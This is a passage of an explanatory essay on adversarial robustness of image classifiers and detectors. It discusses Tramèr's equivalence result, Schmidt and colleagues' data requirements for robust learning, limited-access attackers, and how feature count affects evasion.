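Most of these numbers come from tests against fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as approximations of the worst case. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the numbers only if they are taken to hold for every attack within the budget.

The theorem also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

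### How much more data does robustness take?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main model, an image has d features, which follow Gaussian distributions centred on θ for one class and −θ for the other. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, with the signs reversed for those from the second class.

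Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on a single example is more than 99.9% accurate on unaltered inputs. But if an attacker can move every feature by 0.25, the classifier's accuracy falls to about 50%.

The attack changes the classifier's score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute weights should average 1, but noise in the single training example raises their average to about 4, so the attack can cancel the entire gap between an average input and the boundary. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which raises accuracy under attack to more than 99.9%.

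In general, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better in this model. Real classifiers show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

Tramèr notes that detectors also need this extra data. His construction uses a finished detector and no further training data, so if n examples are too few to learn a classifier that is robust at ε/2, they are also too few to learn a classifier and detector that are together robust at ε. In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed is proportional to ε², so halving the distance divides it by four. By this argument, adding a detector could save at most about three quarters of the examples.

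The examples in these theorems are pictures labelled with their correct class, such as "truck", not images labelled benign or adversarial. An attack program can generate any number of adversarial examples from the same pictures without adding a new picture. The result is therefore a reason to collect more source images, but it doesn't establish a minimum number of labelled attacks or show that any particular number of pictures is enough.

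This is also consistent with SimCat's good results from fifty pairs, which were for an ordinary attack. SimCat also relies on an encoder trained on all of ImageNet, so the fifty pairs were a small part of its total training data.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data and how the system learns. When every feature is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each altered feature to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. This may be why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's result to show that a system can need fewer examples if it can both reject inputs and learn from the unlabelled inputs it has to classify.

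### When the attacker has limited access

Many attackers cannot download the classifier or the detector. A detector can make their work harder even if a perfect-knowledge attack would defeat it. They can train a similar detector, attack that, and hope the same images also fool the real one, but this takes data and computing time, and some of the images will fail.

Carlini and Wagner found that attackers with limited knowledge of a detector could often still fool it, so secrecy is an unreliable defence. Secrecy may be especially weak for a detector that needs little data. SimCat's encoder is public, and if a defender can fit the detector with fifty pairs, an attacker may be able to fit a close imitation with as few. Rojas mentions a proposal by Meng and Chen to train many detectors from different random starting points and choose one at random for each input. An attacker would then have to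 fool most of them to be confident of success.

A detector can also expose an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. If each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through and the detector flags every failure, the attacker needs five attempts on average and sets off four alarms. An operator who blocks an account after two alarms would stop 64% of such attackers. Blocking accounts works less well if attackers can easily open new ones, or if false alarms are so common that the operator ignores them.

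Some attackers may want the system to reject inputs, for example to overwhelm the people who check flagged images. The usual definition of robustness with a detector counts rejecting any altered image as a success, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a measure that also penalizes rejections, by an amount that depends on how far the image is from its source. A system that rejects slightly altered images can then score worse than one that rejects only heavily altered ones.

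### Do fewer features help against an adaptive attacker?

In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, using fewer features makes a linear detector harder to evade. Suppose the ordinary attack shifts the features by Δ = 2, the designer has 50 examples of each class, and an adaptive attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. The attacker can lower an image's score by about 37% of the gap between the average benign and adversarial scores if the detector uses 50 features, and by about eight times the gap if it uses 2,048.

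The reason is the same as in Schmidt and colleagues' model. When examples are scarce, most of the 2,048 weights are largely noise. They do little to help detect the ordinary attack, but the adaptive attacker can exploit each of them to lower the score.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently, and it leaves out the need to keep fooling the classifier. In practice, the attacker changes pixels, and one pixel may affect many features. Extra features can then help the defender if correcting one suspicious feature makes another look abnormal.

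A detector can also be easy to evade when its classifier uses only a few features. LID and the Mahalanobis detector give their final classifier only one number per layer, yet Rojas's attack almost always defeated both on SVHN. Each number depends on many activations, which depend on the whole image, so the attacker can adjust thousands of pixels to keep a few numbers within the normal range.

Experiments that vary the number of features under adaptive attack are hard to find. A useful experiment would retrain the same detector with, say, 10, 50 and 2,048 features, set each version to the same false-alarm rate, and attack each separately with the same pixel budget.
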